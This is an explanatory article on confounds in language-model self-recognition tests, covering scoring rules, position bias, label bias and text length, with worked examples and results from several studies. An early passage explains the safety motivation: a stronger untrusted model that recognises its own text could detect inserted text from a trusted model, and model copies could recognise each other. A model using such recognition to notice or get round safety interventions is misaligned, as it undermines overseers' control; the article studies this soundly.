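# Length, order and perplexity confounds in language model self-recognition tests, and how to normalise them

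## How a paired self-recognition test works

A self-recognition test measures how well a language model can distinguish text it generated earlier from text by another source, such as a person or a different model. In the paired form, the model receives two texts together, one from each source, and has to identify its own. It has no record of the earlier session, so it can use only the texts and whatever it learned in training about its own writing habits. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of cognitive tests for language models, calls this task "amnesic authorship attribution".

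Researchers run these tests mostly because they worry about what models could do if they recognised their own text. Developers now use language models to grade model output, and the grader often produced some of that output itself. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether such a grader prefers its own text because it recognises it. A second worry is situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and the circumstances in which it is running. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, point to safety schemes that insert text from a weaker, trusted model into the context of a stronger model that is not fully trusted. If the stronger model can tell the inserted text from its own, it can detect the intervention. Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in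 Language Models*, imagine two copies of one model acting as lawyers on opposite sides of a dispute, where a copy that recognised the other could simulate its opponent's next move.

### One trial, step by step

In a trial from Panickssery and colleagues, a model is shown a news article and two summaries of it. The model being tested, such as GPT-4, wrote one of the summaries in an earlier session, and this is the *self text*. The *other text* was written by another model or by the person who summarised the article for publication. The prompt contains the article, followed by the summaries under the labels "Summary1" and "Summary2". It is written as a request from a user who needs to organise some summaries but has lost track of which ones the model wrote. The user asks which of the two is the model's and wants only "1" or "2" in reply.

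A language model produces text one *token* at a time. A token is a chunk of text, often a word or part of a word, and in this case a single digit. Before producing each token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. An experimenter with access to these probabilities can therefore see how close the decision was, as well as which digit the model chose.

Suppose the self text is Summary1, and the model gives probability 0.60 to "1" and 0.30 to "2". (The remaining 0.10 lies on other tokens, for instance the first word of a refusal.) Software usually reports the *log probability*, the natural logarithm of the probability, which here is −0.51 for "1" and −1.20 for "2". Two quantities then describe the trial:

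- confidence in the self text = p(self) / (p(self) + p(other)) = 0.60 / 0.90 = 0.67
- *log-odds* = log p(self) − log p(other) = −0.51 + 1.20 = 0.69

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. It is zero when the probabilities are equal and positive when the model favours the self text. Log-odds and confidence carry the same information, since confidence equals 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)).

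The researchers then run the trial again with the summaries swapped, because many models favour one position regardless of the text. If the self text is now Summary2, and the model gives 0.50 to "1" and 0.40 to "2", its confidence in the self text drops to 0.40 / (0.50 + 0.40), or 0.44.

Panickssery and colleagues score this pair by averaging the two confidences, which gives 0.56. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, count the presentations in which the digit for the self text had the higher probability. It did in one of the two presentations, so their rule gives 50%. Both rules are defensible, but they produce different numbers from the same four probabilities, so a "score" from one paper is not directly comparable with an "accuracy" from another.

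The *chance level* is the accuracy expected from blind guessing, which is 50% with two options and 20% with five. On 1,000 independent pairs, a guesser will score between about 47% and 53% in 95% of tests. A pair shown in both orders still counts as one independent pair. A model that scores well below 50% is not guessing either. If it picks the other text 80% of the time, it can tell the two sources apart very well but is labelling them the wrong way round.

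A score well above 50% rules out blind guessing, but it doesn't show that the model recognised its own text. If GPT-4's summaries are longer than the human ones and GPT-4 tends to choose the longer text, it will score above 50% without recognising anything. Length is then a *confound*, meaning a feature that differs between the model's own texts and other texts and can raise or lower the score independently of recognition. Perplexity, which measures how well the tested model predicts a text, could also be a confound. *Normalisation* is any step in the test design or later analysis that stops a confound from affecting the score. Examples include showing every pair in both orders and cutting all texts to the same length.

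### The main designs

An early version of the test came out of a 2023 hackathon. In *Turing Mirror*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Lutz and colleagues (2023) took 189 short human-written fables, gave the moral of each to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2, and had each model write a new fable to fit it. The models then judged pairs of fables. Some pairs contained the judging model's own fable and one by a human or another model. Other pairs contained none of its own text, and it only had to say which fable was written by a human. Each model made 1,890 judgements.

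Panickssery and colleagues sampled 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets that include human summaries. XSUM summaries are a single sentence, and CNN/DailyMail summaries are a few short highlights. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model wrote summaries to matching specifications, at most 30 words for XSUM and three or four lines of under 20 words for CNN. To remove some giveaways, the researchers stripped bullet points and opening phrases and matched punctuation and initial capitals to the human style. They use "self" in what they call a prosaic sense, meaning that the same underlying model wrote the text and judges it, without claiming that the model has any representation of itself.

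The Situational Awareness Dataset, or SAD (Laine and colleagues, 2024), uses continuations instead of summaries. As Li and colleagues describe the procedure in their adaptation, the model receives the first 128 characters of a human text and continues it, and the human text's original continuation serves as the alternative. The model then receives such a pair, labelled "Entity 1" and "Entity 2". In one sub-task it must identify which entity it is. In the other it receives a fresh pair of texts and must match each to the right entity. This is a different skill, because a model could match every text correctly without being able to identify which entity it is.

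Davidson and colleagues wanted a test that outsiders could run on commercial models, whose providers rarely release probabilities, so they used only the models' answers. They based it on the security questions that banks ask. They told each of ten models, including GPT-4, three Claude 3 models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and two sizes of Llama 3, to write a question whose answer would help it determine whether another instance of itself or a different model had responded. Some questions asked for a poem or for a count of the letter "e" in a sentence, and many asked for an arbitrary choice, such as inventing an entity and describing three of its powers. An arbitrary choice has no correct answer, but a model that could anticipate its own choices would have some evidence of which answer was its own.

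The researchers had all ten models answer the questions without telling them the purpose, with either no length limit or a cap of 100 or 250 words. They discarded answers that named a model or its maker. They then showed each model two, three or five answers to a question, including its own, and asked it to pick the one it had written. Each model made more than 45,000 choices across all settings.

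Accuracy with five options is not comparable with accuracy with two, so Davidson and colleagues convert everything to a two-option scale. They assume that the model assigns every answer a hidden score and picks the highest. Scores for other texts come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the score for the self text comes from one with mean X and the same variance. X stands for the strength of the model's pull towards its own answer. For n options,

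accuracy = P(the self text's score is the highest of the n scores),

and this rises steadily with X, so one can work backwards from an observed accuracy to X and then forwards to the accuracy that the same X would produce with two options. If X is 1, for example, the model should be right about 76% of the time with two options, 63% with three and 49% with five. The conversion assumes that the scores are independent of one another. It also says nothing about where the pull comes from: X would be just as large for a model that chose its own answers because they were longer.

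Ackerman and Nina Panickssery (the summaries paper is by Arjun Panickssery) focused on one small open model, the 8-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3, because they could read its probabilities and internal activations directly. They used 1,000 texts each from CNN, XSUM and SAD, and 1,188 from DOLLY, a task set from which they took summaries of Wikipedia articles and information extracted from them. The texts they compared with Llama 3's own came from humans and from models including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Like Arjun Panickssery and colleagues, they showed the source article alongside the candidates, and they added the writer's instructions. Their summaries are under 100 tokens long, which leaves little style to judge, but a reader who has the article can also see which facts the writer kept.

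They also had a different aim, which was to separate "true" recognition, which requires knowledge of one's own writing style, from the ability to notice that two sets of texts differ consistently or that one looks more human.

### Results that disagree

The most prominent result in this literature is from Panickssery and colleagues, who report that GPT-4 was 73.5% accurate at distinguishing its own summaries from those of humans and two other models. They add that all three of their models exceeded 50%, but the paper's averaged confidence scores give little support for this in the two weaker models. Llama 2 scored 0.514 on XSUM and 0.505 on CNN, and GPT-3.5 scored 0.535 and 0.481, compared with 0.672 and 0.747 for GPT-4. The evidence for recognition without special training therefore rests largely on one model doing one kind of task.

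A few months later, Davidson and colleagues found no general or consistent self-recognition in any of their ten models, including GPT-4. Some models picked their own answers more than 90% of the time on particular questions, but no more than five of the ten models exceeded 70% on any one question. Models also did no better on questions they had written themselves. The researchers thought the overall pattern looked like a preference for the best answer, regardless of which model wrote it.

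Results from the other tests are mixed. In the fables study, GPT-4 scored below chance at telling its own fables from those of other models, while the older GPT-3.5 did well. On SAD, results varied by model, with some clearly above chance, according to the survey of earlier work in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Ackerman and Panickssery found that the Llama 3 chat model could tell its own text from human text in all four of their datasets, but its success against other models' text depended heavily on length.

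Davidson and colleagues offer several possible reasons for their disagreement with the summaries paper: the summarisation task itself, the smaller panel of models, the short and structured outputs, or different versions of the same models. Two years later, St. Amand and colleagues tested 21 models in several formats and favoured test design as the explanation. Accuracy varied with the number of texts shown, the type of task, and whether the candidate text appeared in the user's message or as the model's own earlier turn. This suggests that the 2024 papers disagree largely because they measured different things. That is plausible, but St. Amand and colleagues did not control for length, so their results don't show how much of the variation is due to recognition.

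GPT-4 and Llama 2 are several generations old, so these early figures, including the 73.5%, should not be read as estimates for current systems. Later models have not improved uniformly. In the paired format, St. Amand and colleagues found accuracies of roughly 80% or more for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 on all four of their task types, but significantly below 50% for Llama 3.1 8B on more than one. *Know Thyself?* (2025) instead gave ten models one text at a time. According to St. Amand and colleagues, most of those models did little better than chance when they had to name the author from a list.

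### The cost of a wrong score

Confounds can make a self-recognition score too high or too low, and both errors can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a judge model scores 70% only because it picks the longer text and its own texts are longer. A developer who believes this false positive may try to disguise authorship, a countermeasure that Panickssery and colleagues suggest, but the judge will still favour longer texts. Anyone who cites the score as evidence of situational awareness would also be mistaken, since a program that only counts words could match it. A false negative occurs when a confound hides a real ability, for instance when the other texts are longer and the judge picks them over its own for that reason. Benchmark designers might then let the model grade its own work because they assume it cannot recognise it, and a safety team might rely on inserted text going unnoticed when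 the model can in fact spot it.

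## Presentation order and position bias

Position bias is a tendency to choose the text in a given position, regardless of its content. It is the easiest confound to control, because the experimenter decides the order of the texts. Showing every pair in both orders stops the bias from producing a false positive. But a strong bias can still hide a real self-recognition ability, and the extent to which it does depends on the scoring rule.

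### Bias and sensitivity

Two numbers are enough for a simple description of how a model chooses. Let *b* stand for position bias and *d* for sensitivity to authorship. The log-odds of choosing the first text are then

- b + d when the self text comes first
- b − d when the self text comes second.

A positive b means the model leans towards the first position, and a negative b means it leans towards the second. A positive d means the model leans towards its own text in either position. Swapping the order can separate d from b, but a positive d can still come from another confound, such as length.

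A hypothetical model with b = 3 and d = 0.5 strongly favours the first position and slightly favours its own text. When its own text is first, the log-odds of choosing it are 3.5, a probability of 0.971. When its own text is second, the log-odds of choosing the first text are 2.5, so the probability of choosing its own is only 0.076.

Suppose every pair in the test behaves this way. The table shows the result under five scoring rules, next to the result for a model with the same d and no position bias.

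| Scoring rule | b = 0, d = 0.5 | b = 3, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the self text, shown first only | 62% | 97% |
| Probability of the self text, averaged over both orders | 62% | 52% |
| Share of trials in which the self text had the higher probability | 100% | 50% |
| Share of pairs in which the self text had the higher averaged probability | 100% | 100% |
| Log-odds for the self text, averaged over both orders | 0.5 | 0.5 |

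The 97% figure is an error. A test that always puts the self text first measures b + d, and its data cannot separate the two.

Averaging the probabilities gets the direction right, since the result is above 50% exactly when d is positive. But a strong bias pulls the average towards 50%, because a change in log-odds barely moves a probability that is near 0 or 1. Llama 2, one of the weaker models, scored 0.514 on the XSUM summaries with this kind of average. If Llama 2 had no position bias, that score would imply a d of about 0.06. With b = 3, it would imply a d of about 0.3, and an unbiased model with that d would score 57%. A score close to 0.5 from a heavily biased model is therefore weak evidence that the model can't tell the texts apart.

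Counting correct trials, as Ackerman and Panickssery did, measures whether authorship affects the model's choice more than position does. Whenever the position bias is larger than the sensitivity to authorship, the model picks the same position in both orders and is right in one of them. The resulting 50% accurately describes how the model would behave if someone showed it each pair once, in random order, and took its preferred answer, but it is a poor measure of what the model can detect.

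Scoring each pair by its averaged probability records only the direction of the model's preference once the position bias has cancelled. The model scores 100% despite its weak preference because the rule ignores strength, and a d of 0.01 on every pair would give the same score. In real data, d varies from pair to pair. If it followed a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, the rule would give about 69%. The rule works well for detecting a faint but consistent signal, but it is a poor measure of the signal's strength.

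Averaging the log-odds recovers d, because +3.5 and −2.5 average to 0.5 and b drops out. It is the natural choice for comparing models or relating d to other features of the texts. But it requires the model's probabilities, and because log-odds have no upper limit, a few pairs on which the model is almost certain can dominate the mean. An experimenter who sees only the model's answers can approximate the average by calculating how often the model picks the self text in each order, converting both shares to log-odds and averaging them. This approximation treats d as the same for every pair, and it fails if either share is 0 or 1.

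### How strong the bias is

Panickssery and colleagues found a substantial position bias in all three models they tested on summaries. When they swapped the order of the two summaries, GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%. These rates are averages over two tasks, recognising one's own summary and choosing the better one, so the rates for recognition alone may differ.

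In the formula, a choice reverses when b is larger than d in absolute size. Each reversed pair contributes exactly one right answer out of two, so the reversal rate limits how far trial accuracy can be from 50%. If Llama 2's 89% held for recognition, its trial accuracy would have to be between 44.5% and 55.5%, regardless of how well it could recognise its own text. For GPT-4 the range would be 12.5% to 87.5%. Differences in position bias could therefore explain some of the gap in trial accuracy between strong and weak models.

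Position bias differs between models. Davidson and colleagues found a strong bias towards the last answer in Claude 3 Opus and towards the first in Llama 3 8B. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no bias with two answers but a strong bias towards the last positions with three or five. A correction that works for one model or number of options may therefore not work for another.

They also found that the bias grew with the combined length of the two answers. This is separate from the problem of one answer being longer than the other, because two answers of equal length can both be long. Accuracy also changed with combined length, but the pattern varied by model. Gemini usually picked other models' answers over its own, but its accuracy rose above chance in a middle range of combined length.

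Part of such a pattern could arise without any change in recognition. If d stays at 0.5 while b rises from 1 for short pairs to 3 for long ones, the averaged probability falls from 60% to 52%. Someone who plotted accuracy against length might wrongly conclude that the model recognises itself better in short texts. Gemini's change of sign needs another explanation, because a bias that cancels across orders can shrink a preference but can't reverse it.

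Davidson and colleagues found that models tended to be more accurate when they chose against their usual position. Claude 3 Opus generally preferred the last answer, but it was right more often when it picked the first. The invented model shows the same pattern. If it answers in proportion to its probabilities, it is right 51% of the time when it picks the first text and 72% of the time when it picks the second, because it rarely picks the second unless something in the text favours that answer. Researchers who can't see a model's probabilities could look for this sign of position bias in its answers when overall accuracy is near chance.

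### Three or more options

The same group's conversion to a two-option scale, outlined earlier, rests on hidden scores whose mean is X for the self text and 0 for the others. Suppose the self text happens to score z. Any one rival scores lower with probability Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, so all n − 1 rivals score lower with probability Φ(z) to the power n − 1. Averaging over the possible values of z gives

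accuracy(n) = ∫ φ(z − X) · Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

where φ is the normal density. With two options this reduces to Φ(X / √2). A model that is right 33% of the time with five options, or 48% with three, has an X of about 0.5, which becomes 64% on the two-option scale.

If the assumptions hold, the converted accuracies for two, three and five options should be equal. For many of the ten models, they were close. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B did better than expected with more options, while GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x22B did better with two. Davidson and colleagues suggest that answer length and the number of choices could explain these differences. They also checked whether a model's preference between two answers stayed the same when a third was present. Among cases where the model had a firm preference both with and without the third answer, the preference stayed the same in 985 and reversed in 18, summed over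 all ten models. This is reassuring, although firm preferences are also the ones that position is least likely to change.

The conversion has no term for position. The paper's appendix adds one by raising the score of whichever text is in the favoured position by β. With two options, the chance of picking the self text is then Φ((X + β) / √2) when it is in the favoured position and Φ((X − β) / √2) when it is in the other. This is the b and d formula with a normal curve in place of the logistic one. If X is 1 and β is 2, the model is right 98% of the time in one order and 24% in the other, or 61% on average. Converting 61% back without correcting for the bias gives an X of 0.4 instead of 1.

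Position bias therefore makes a model's tendency to choose its own text look weaker than it is, and the size of this effect varies with the number of options. Gemini is a likely example, since its bias appeared only with three or more options.

### Interval bias in psychophysics

Psychologists who study perception have dealt with this problem for decades. In a *two-alternative forced-choice* task, a person receives two stimuli, often one after the other, and must say which contained a faint signal. A simpler design presents one stimulus and asks whether it contained the signal, but the result depends on how readily the person says yes. Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, explain that most laboratories favour forced choice for this reason, but note that some researchers doubt it is free of response bias.

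García Pérez and Alcalá Quintana (2011), in *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks*, reanalysed published data and found that accuracy often depended on whether the signal came in the first or the second interval, an effect they describe as strong and prevalent. Changing the design only changes the kind of bias. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* associates forced choice with position bias and single presentation with a bias towards one of the two answers.

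This literature raises two difficulties for the b and d formula. The first is that the formula treats d as the same in both orders, which may not hold. In *Improving the estimation of psychometric functions in 2AFC discrimination tasks*, García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana recount earlier work by Ulrich and Vorberg in which the psychometric function, the curve that relates a person's answers to the strength of the stimulus, can differ between the two orders in slope as well as in location. The formula's b describes a difference in location, but a difference in slope would mean that the person is more sensitive in one order than in the other.

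Suppose a language model's sensitivity is d₁ when the self text comes first and d₂ when it comes second. Averaging the log-odds over both orders then gives the mean of d₁ and d₂, which is still a sensible summary, but the estimate of the position bias b is off by half the difference between d₁ and d₂. Showing a pair once in each order yields only two numbers, too few to detect this error, so papers should at least report the results for each order separately.

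Bias also may not shift answers by a constant amount. A person who can't tell the stimuli apart may guess, and may habitually guess "first". García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017) build on this idea in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*. They argue that order effects make data pooled over both orders uninterpretable, and that biased guessing makes it impossible to separate what people perceive from how they decide. They propose a third answer that lets people say they are undecided.

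The two accounts imply different treatment of reversed pairs, in which the model picks a different text when the order is swapped. If the model was undecided and defaulted to the position it usually picks, the pair provides no evidence about authorship and can be discarded. If position adds a constant bias, the model may still have a weak preference that the bias outweighed, and discarding the pair loses that evidence.

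*Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* fitted both kinds of account to 19 sets of human judgements with a significant decisional bias. The push, modelled as a shifted criterion, fitted better in all but one. Those people were judging whether something was clockwise or anticlockwise, so the result doesn't settle the question for language models. Anyone with a model's probabilities can test this directly by averaging the log-odds of the *first* text over both orders, which gives an estimate of b for each pair. A constant push should give similar estimates for all pairs, whereas habitual guessing should give large estimates for some pairs and estimates near zero for the rest.

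### Changing the order

With two options, showing every pair in both orders only doubles the number of prompts. It puts the self text in each position equally often. It also gives both numbers needed to estimate b and d for each pair, so it works even if b varies from pair to pair.

Choosing one order at random for each pair halves the number of queries, but the bias then cancels only on average. Out of 100 pairs, a random draw could easily put the self text first in 55, which would raise the invented model's expected accuracy from 52% to 57%. Fixing the split at 50–50 prevents this, but each pair still has only a single reading, in which b and d are mixed.

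The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of options. With two options, Davidson and colleagues could show each model its own answer against each of nine rival answers in both orders, which takes 18 prompts per question. With five options, there are 15,120 ways to choose four rivals and arrange all five answers, so they sampled 30 arrangements per question. *Cyclic permutation* uses fewer prompts by rotating the options one place at a time until each has appeared in every position. For n options, this takes n prompts instead of the n! needed for every ordering, so a set of five takes 5 prompts instead of 120.

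None of these schemes guarantees a usable result if the position bias is strong enough. Davidson and colleagues note that when β is much larger than the difference between the texts, averaging the answers over orders gives chance performance. Even a moderate bias, they add, may require repeated sampling in each order, which soon takes a lot of compute. These limits apply when only the model's answers are available, since averaging the log-odds can still detect the difference if the probabilities are accessible.

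Panickssery and colleagues also tried discarding "ambiguous" pairs, meaning those on which a model reversed its choice. They report that the remaining pairs still showed self-recognition without special training, and that this method revealed differences between the two news datasets. The drawback is lost data, since only about one pair in nine would remain at Llama 2's reversal rate.

A less obvious problem is that, if the bias is constant, the unreversed pairs are the easiest ones. In the earlier case, where d has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, a model with no position bias keeps all its pairs and picks the self text in 69% of them. With b = 1 it keeps 38% of the pairs and scores 82%. With b = 2 it keeps 7% and scores 91%. Sensitivity is the same in all three cases, yet the more biased model looks better at recognising itself. Scores on unreversed pairs can show the direction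 of a preference, but they shouldn't be used to rank models.

### Labels and places

Swapping two texts changes both their positions and their labels, because "Summary1" always comes before "Summary2". A model could therefore choose the first text because it comes first, or because the model is biased towards the answer "1".

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these two causes on ordinary exam questions. They tested 20 models and found that order had large effects. Llama 30B, for instance, answered 53.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Its accuracy rose to 68.2% when the researchers moved all the correct answers to option A, and fell to 41.2% when they moved them to D.

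To find the cause, they first shuffled the labels, so that "B" might mark the first option, and then removed the labels and had the model choose the content directly. They grouped questions by the label of the correct answer, calculated accuracy for each group, and used the standard deviation of those accuracies as the measure of bias. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, it was 5.5 points with normal labels, 5.1 with shuffled labels and 1.0 with none, so the preference followed the label more than the position. Most models showed this pattern, but some kept a pronounced bias without labels. In two sizes of Llama 2, removing the labels even raised the bias slightly on two of the three exams, which suggests that a label preference and a position preference had been offsetting each other.

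A self-recognition test can also separate place bias from label bias by using four layouts per pair, crossing the order of the texts with the order of the labels. If p is the place bias and t is the label bias, the measured bias b is p + t when "1" comes first and p − t when "2" comes first. The average of the two values is p, and half their difference is t.

Using all four layouts takes four prompts instead of two, and a list that starts with "2" is unusual. In Zheng's experiment, shuffling the labels cut GPT-3.5's accuracy on MMLU from 67.2% to 63.9%. Zheng and colleagues also advise against removing the labels, because this usually lowers accuracy. Swapping the texts cancels p and t together, so two prompts are enough if the aim is only to estimate d. The four layouts are useful for explaining a bias or predicting the effect of a different labelling scheme.

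Asking the model to be fair is not an effective alternative. When the same researchers told GPT-3.5 that the options were in random order and that it should consider them without bias, the spread on MMLU rose from 5.5 to 6.1.

### Estimating the bias and subtracting it

If b were the same for every pair, one could measure it on a few pairs and subtract it from the results on the rest. Zheng and colleagues based their method, PriDe, on this idea. They assume that the probability a model gives to a label is proportional to a *prior* for that label multiplied by the model's belief in the content beside it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so with two options the result is again b plus or minus d.

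The experimenter first shows a small sample, for example 5% of the items, in every cyclic order. With two options, averaging the first label's log-odds over both orders, (b + d) and (b − d), gives b. The experimenter averages the estimated priors over the sample, shows every remaining item once, divides the observed probabilities by the averaged prior and rescales them to sum to one. With a 5% sample, 1,000 pairs take 1,050 prompts instead of 2,000, and 1,000 items with five options take 1,200 instead of 5,000.

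The method depends on b being stable. Zheng and colleagues found that a prior estimated on one subject transferred well to other subjects. Davidson and colleagues object that the bias in their own data changed with the number and length of the answers, so one prior per model can't be enough.

Their objection matters a great deal when d is small. Suppose b is 1 on short pairs and 5 on long ones, d is 0.5 throughout, and the method subtracts the average b of 3. Short pairs are then left with a bias of two units towards the second position, and long pairs with a bias of two units towards the first. Both errors are larger than d, so the model's corrected choice is right in one order and wrong in the other, and its accuracy is 50% if the orders are balanced. Estimating b separately for several bands of length would help, but each band needs its own sample. For two options, presenting every pair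 in both orders is simpler and safer.

An older approach estimates the prior without using any test items. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) introduced *contextual calibration*, which replaces the input text with a content-free string such as "N/A", measures the probability the model gives each answer, and uses those probabilities to correct later outputs. On AGNews, a news topic classification dataset, it raised the accuracy of a 175-billion-parameter model from 43.9% to 73.9% with no worked examples in the prompt.

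It is harder to make a content-free input for a task that compares texts. According to *Batch Calibration* (2023), a prompt with "N/A" as both the question and the sentence that might answer it pushed models towards "entailment", probably because the two strings match. In a self-recognition test, a pair of "N/A" strings is also very short, so if position bias grows with combined length, it will underestimate the bias for pairs of long answers.

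Later methods are more elaborate. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) describes CalibraEval, which learns a function that maps observed probabilities to unbiased ones. The paper itself proposes reducing the bias through further training. This may suit a developer who wants a more reliable grader, but it is less suitable for measuring self-recognition because it changes the model the researchers set out to study.

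### Position bias in current models

Most of the figures above come from models released in 2023 and 2024. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested newer ones, from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 to GPT-5.2 and the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4. They moved the correct answers on MMLU to each of the four answer positions in turn and measured the gap between each model's best and worst accuracy. They conclude that the bias is pronounced in models below 32 billion parameters, shrinks with scale, and almost disappears in thinking models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer.

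When models answered directly, without examples or reasoning, the gap did not shrink consistently with model size. It was 15.3 points for the smallest Qwen3 model, 6.6 for the 8-billion-parameter version and 12.1 for the 235-billion-parameter version, compared with 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Most self-recognition tests ask for direct answers, so using a large model doesn't justify testing only one order.

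Reasoning reduced the gap more consistently than model size did. Asking models to think step by step cut the gap to 5.1 points for the smallest model and 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4, but GPT-5.2 stayed at 3.6. Even with this prompt, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points on Chinese questions. The finding about thinking models comes from two systems, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, and DeepSeek-V4 had little bias left to remove.

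Li and colleagues tested models on exam questions, where position bias probably looks smaller than it would in a self-recognition test. A model that knows the answer has a large d, so b rarely changes its choice. With b = 1 and d = 4, the probability of choosing the right answer is 99% in one position and 95% in the other, a gap of 4 points. With the same b and d = 0.5, the probabilities are 82% and 38%. A bias that hardly shows on MMLU could therefore decide many choices between two similar summaries.

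Thinking models also need a different scoring procedure. Such a model has usually settled on one of the texts during its reasoning, before it gives its answer, so the final token's probability is a poor measure of how close the decision was. The experimenter has to run each order several times and use the share of runs in which the model picks the self text.

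## Text length

Showing every pair in both orders removes the effect of position but not of length. If a model prefers longer texts, its self-recognition score will still be higher when its own texts are usually longer, and lower when they are usually shorter.

One more term in the earlier formula shows both effects. Let *c* stand for the model's preference for the longer text, and suppose that position bias has already cancelled. The log-odds of choosing the self text are then

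- d + c when the self text is longer
- d − c when the self text is shorter.

The table shows the average probability of choosing the self text when c is 1, for a model that can't recognise its own text (d = 0) and one that can slightly (d = 0.5).

| Pairs in which the self text is longer | d = 0, c = 1 | d = 0.5, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 68% | 77% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 30% | 41% | 51% |

The 68% is a false positive and the 51% is a false negative. The second model is equally sensitive to authorship in every row, but its score ranges from 77% to almost exactly chance. When each text is longer half the time, the length preference mostly cancels out, and the model's 60% is close to the 62% it would score with no length preference.

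### The length experiment on Llama 3 8B

Ackerman and Panickssery examined length because their first results seemed too good. The Llama 3 8B chat model could distinguish its own text from human text and, in every dataset except SAD, from other models' text. They then found that the chat model wrote more than the humans in every dataset except DOLLY.

For each comparison, they calculated the median ratio of the length of the model's own text to that of the other text, and the percentage of pairs in which one text was longer. They also correlated the length ratio with the model's choice, measured as the ratio of the probabilities it gave to the two texts.

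| Dataset | Source of the other text | Median length ratio, self to other | Self text longer | Correlation of length ratio with choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Humans | 1.5 | 98% | 0.10 |
| CNN | GPT-3.5 | 1.6 | 98% | 0.15 |
| CNN | GPT-4 | 0.96 | 42% | 0.04 |
| CNN | Llama 2 13B | 1.3 | 81% | 0.25 |
| XSUM | Humans | 1.5 | 96% | 0.21 |
| XSUM | Claude 2 | 1.0 | 55% | 0.31 |
| XSUM | GPT-4 | 1.1 | 76% | 0.22 |
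| SAD | Humans | 1.4 | 83% | 0.03 |
| DOLLY | Humans | 0.71 | 32% | 0.41 |

The percentage column must show the share of pairs in which the self text was longer, not "shorter" as the paper's caption states. A median ratio of 1.5 means the self text was longer in at least half of the pairs, so it can't have been shorter in 98% of them. The percentages fit the ratios in every row if "shorter" is replaced with "longer".

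Read that way, the column also gives the accuracy of a program that always picks the longer text. This accuracy is a *cue-only baseline*, the score of a fixed rule that uses a single cue. Against human summaries on CNN, the program is right 98% of the time, so even a raw accuracy of 95% would be no evidence that the model recognised its own text. On DOLLY it is right only 32% of the time, while a program that always picks the shorter text is right 68% of the time. A paper should report the higher of the two scores, since a model may favour longer or shorter texts. The base version of Llama 3, for example, treated greater length as a sign that someone else wrote the text.

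The correlations are mostly positive but modest. Length could still have strongly affected the choices on CNN, where the correlation is only 0.10. The self text was longer in almost every CNN pair, so the correlation mainly compares pairs in which it was slightly longer with pairs in which it was much longer. A model that always picked the longer text, with the same confidence however large the difference, would show almost no correlation even though length decided every choice. The DOLLY correlation of 0.41 is more informative because either text could be the longer one.

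Ackerman and Panickssery then tried two ways of equalising the lengths. One kept only texts that were already the same length across authors, and the other cut every text to a set number of characters. The results were qualitatively similar, and they reported the second method because it left more texts.

After the texts were cut, the chat model lost all or most of its ability to tell its own text from other models' text, except the base model's, which is sometimes degenerate and therefore easy to spot. Against human text, it stayed above chance in all four datasets, though its accuracy fell in most of them and rose on DOLLY. Its reported success rate was about 66–73%, where a pair counted as correct if the model's own text had the higher averaged probability, however small the difference.

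### How much of the change was due to length

The DOLLY result is the best evidence that length affected the model's choices. Cutting a text removes evidence about who wrote it, which should make recognition harder. If accuracy rises anyway, the cut probably removed something misleading. On DOLLY this was probably the difference in length, since the human texts were usually longer.

The other possible explanation is weaker position bias. Davidson and colleagues found that this model's position bias grows with the combined length of the two texts, so shorter texts might have weakened the bias and raised the number of correct trials. But a weaker bias should have helped on CNN and XSUM too, and accuracy against humans mostly fell outside DOLLY. The reversal on DOLLY fits the length explanation better.

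The drop against other models is harder to interpret. Llama 3's XSUM summaries were longer than Claude 2's in only 55% of pairs, so a preference for the longer text could not have produced a score above 55%. On CNN, its summaries were longer than GPT-4's in 42% of pairs, so the same preference would have lowered the score. Any accuracy well above those figures must have come from something else in the texts, and if it disappeared after the cut, the cut removed that other signal as well as the difference in length.

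Filtering by length gave similar results without cutting any text, which suggests that lost text was not the main cause. However, filtering keeps an unusual set of pairs. The experiment therefore shows that much of the chat model's apparent skill against other models was fragile, but not that all of it came from length.

### Word limits

The simplest remedy is to control length while the models write. Davidson and colleagues added a sentence to each question asking for an answer of at most 100 or 250 words. Every model received the same limit, and the question shown to the judging model included it. They did this partly because they worried that smaller models would handle long inputs badly.

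The length limits changed some individual results but not the main pattern. Weaker models still preferred stronger models' answers to their own, and stronger models still preferred their own. Very long answers are therefore unlikely to explain the pattern. Differences in length could still have contributed, because a limit only sets a maximum. Under a 100-word limit, a model might still be comparing a 95-word answer with a 40-word one.

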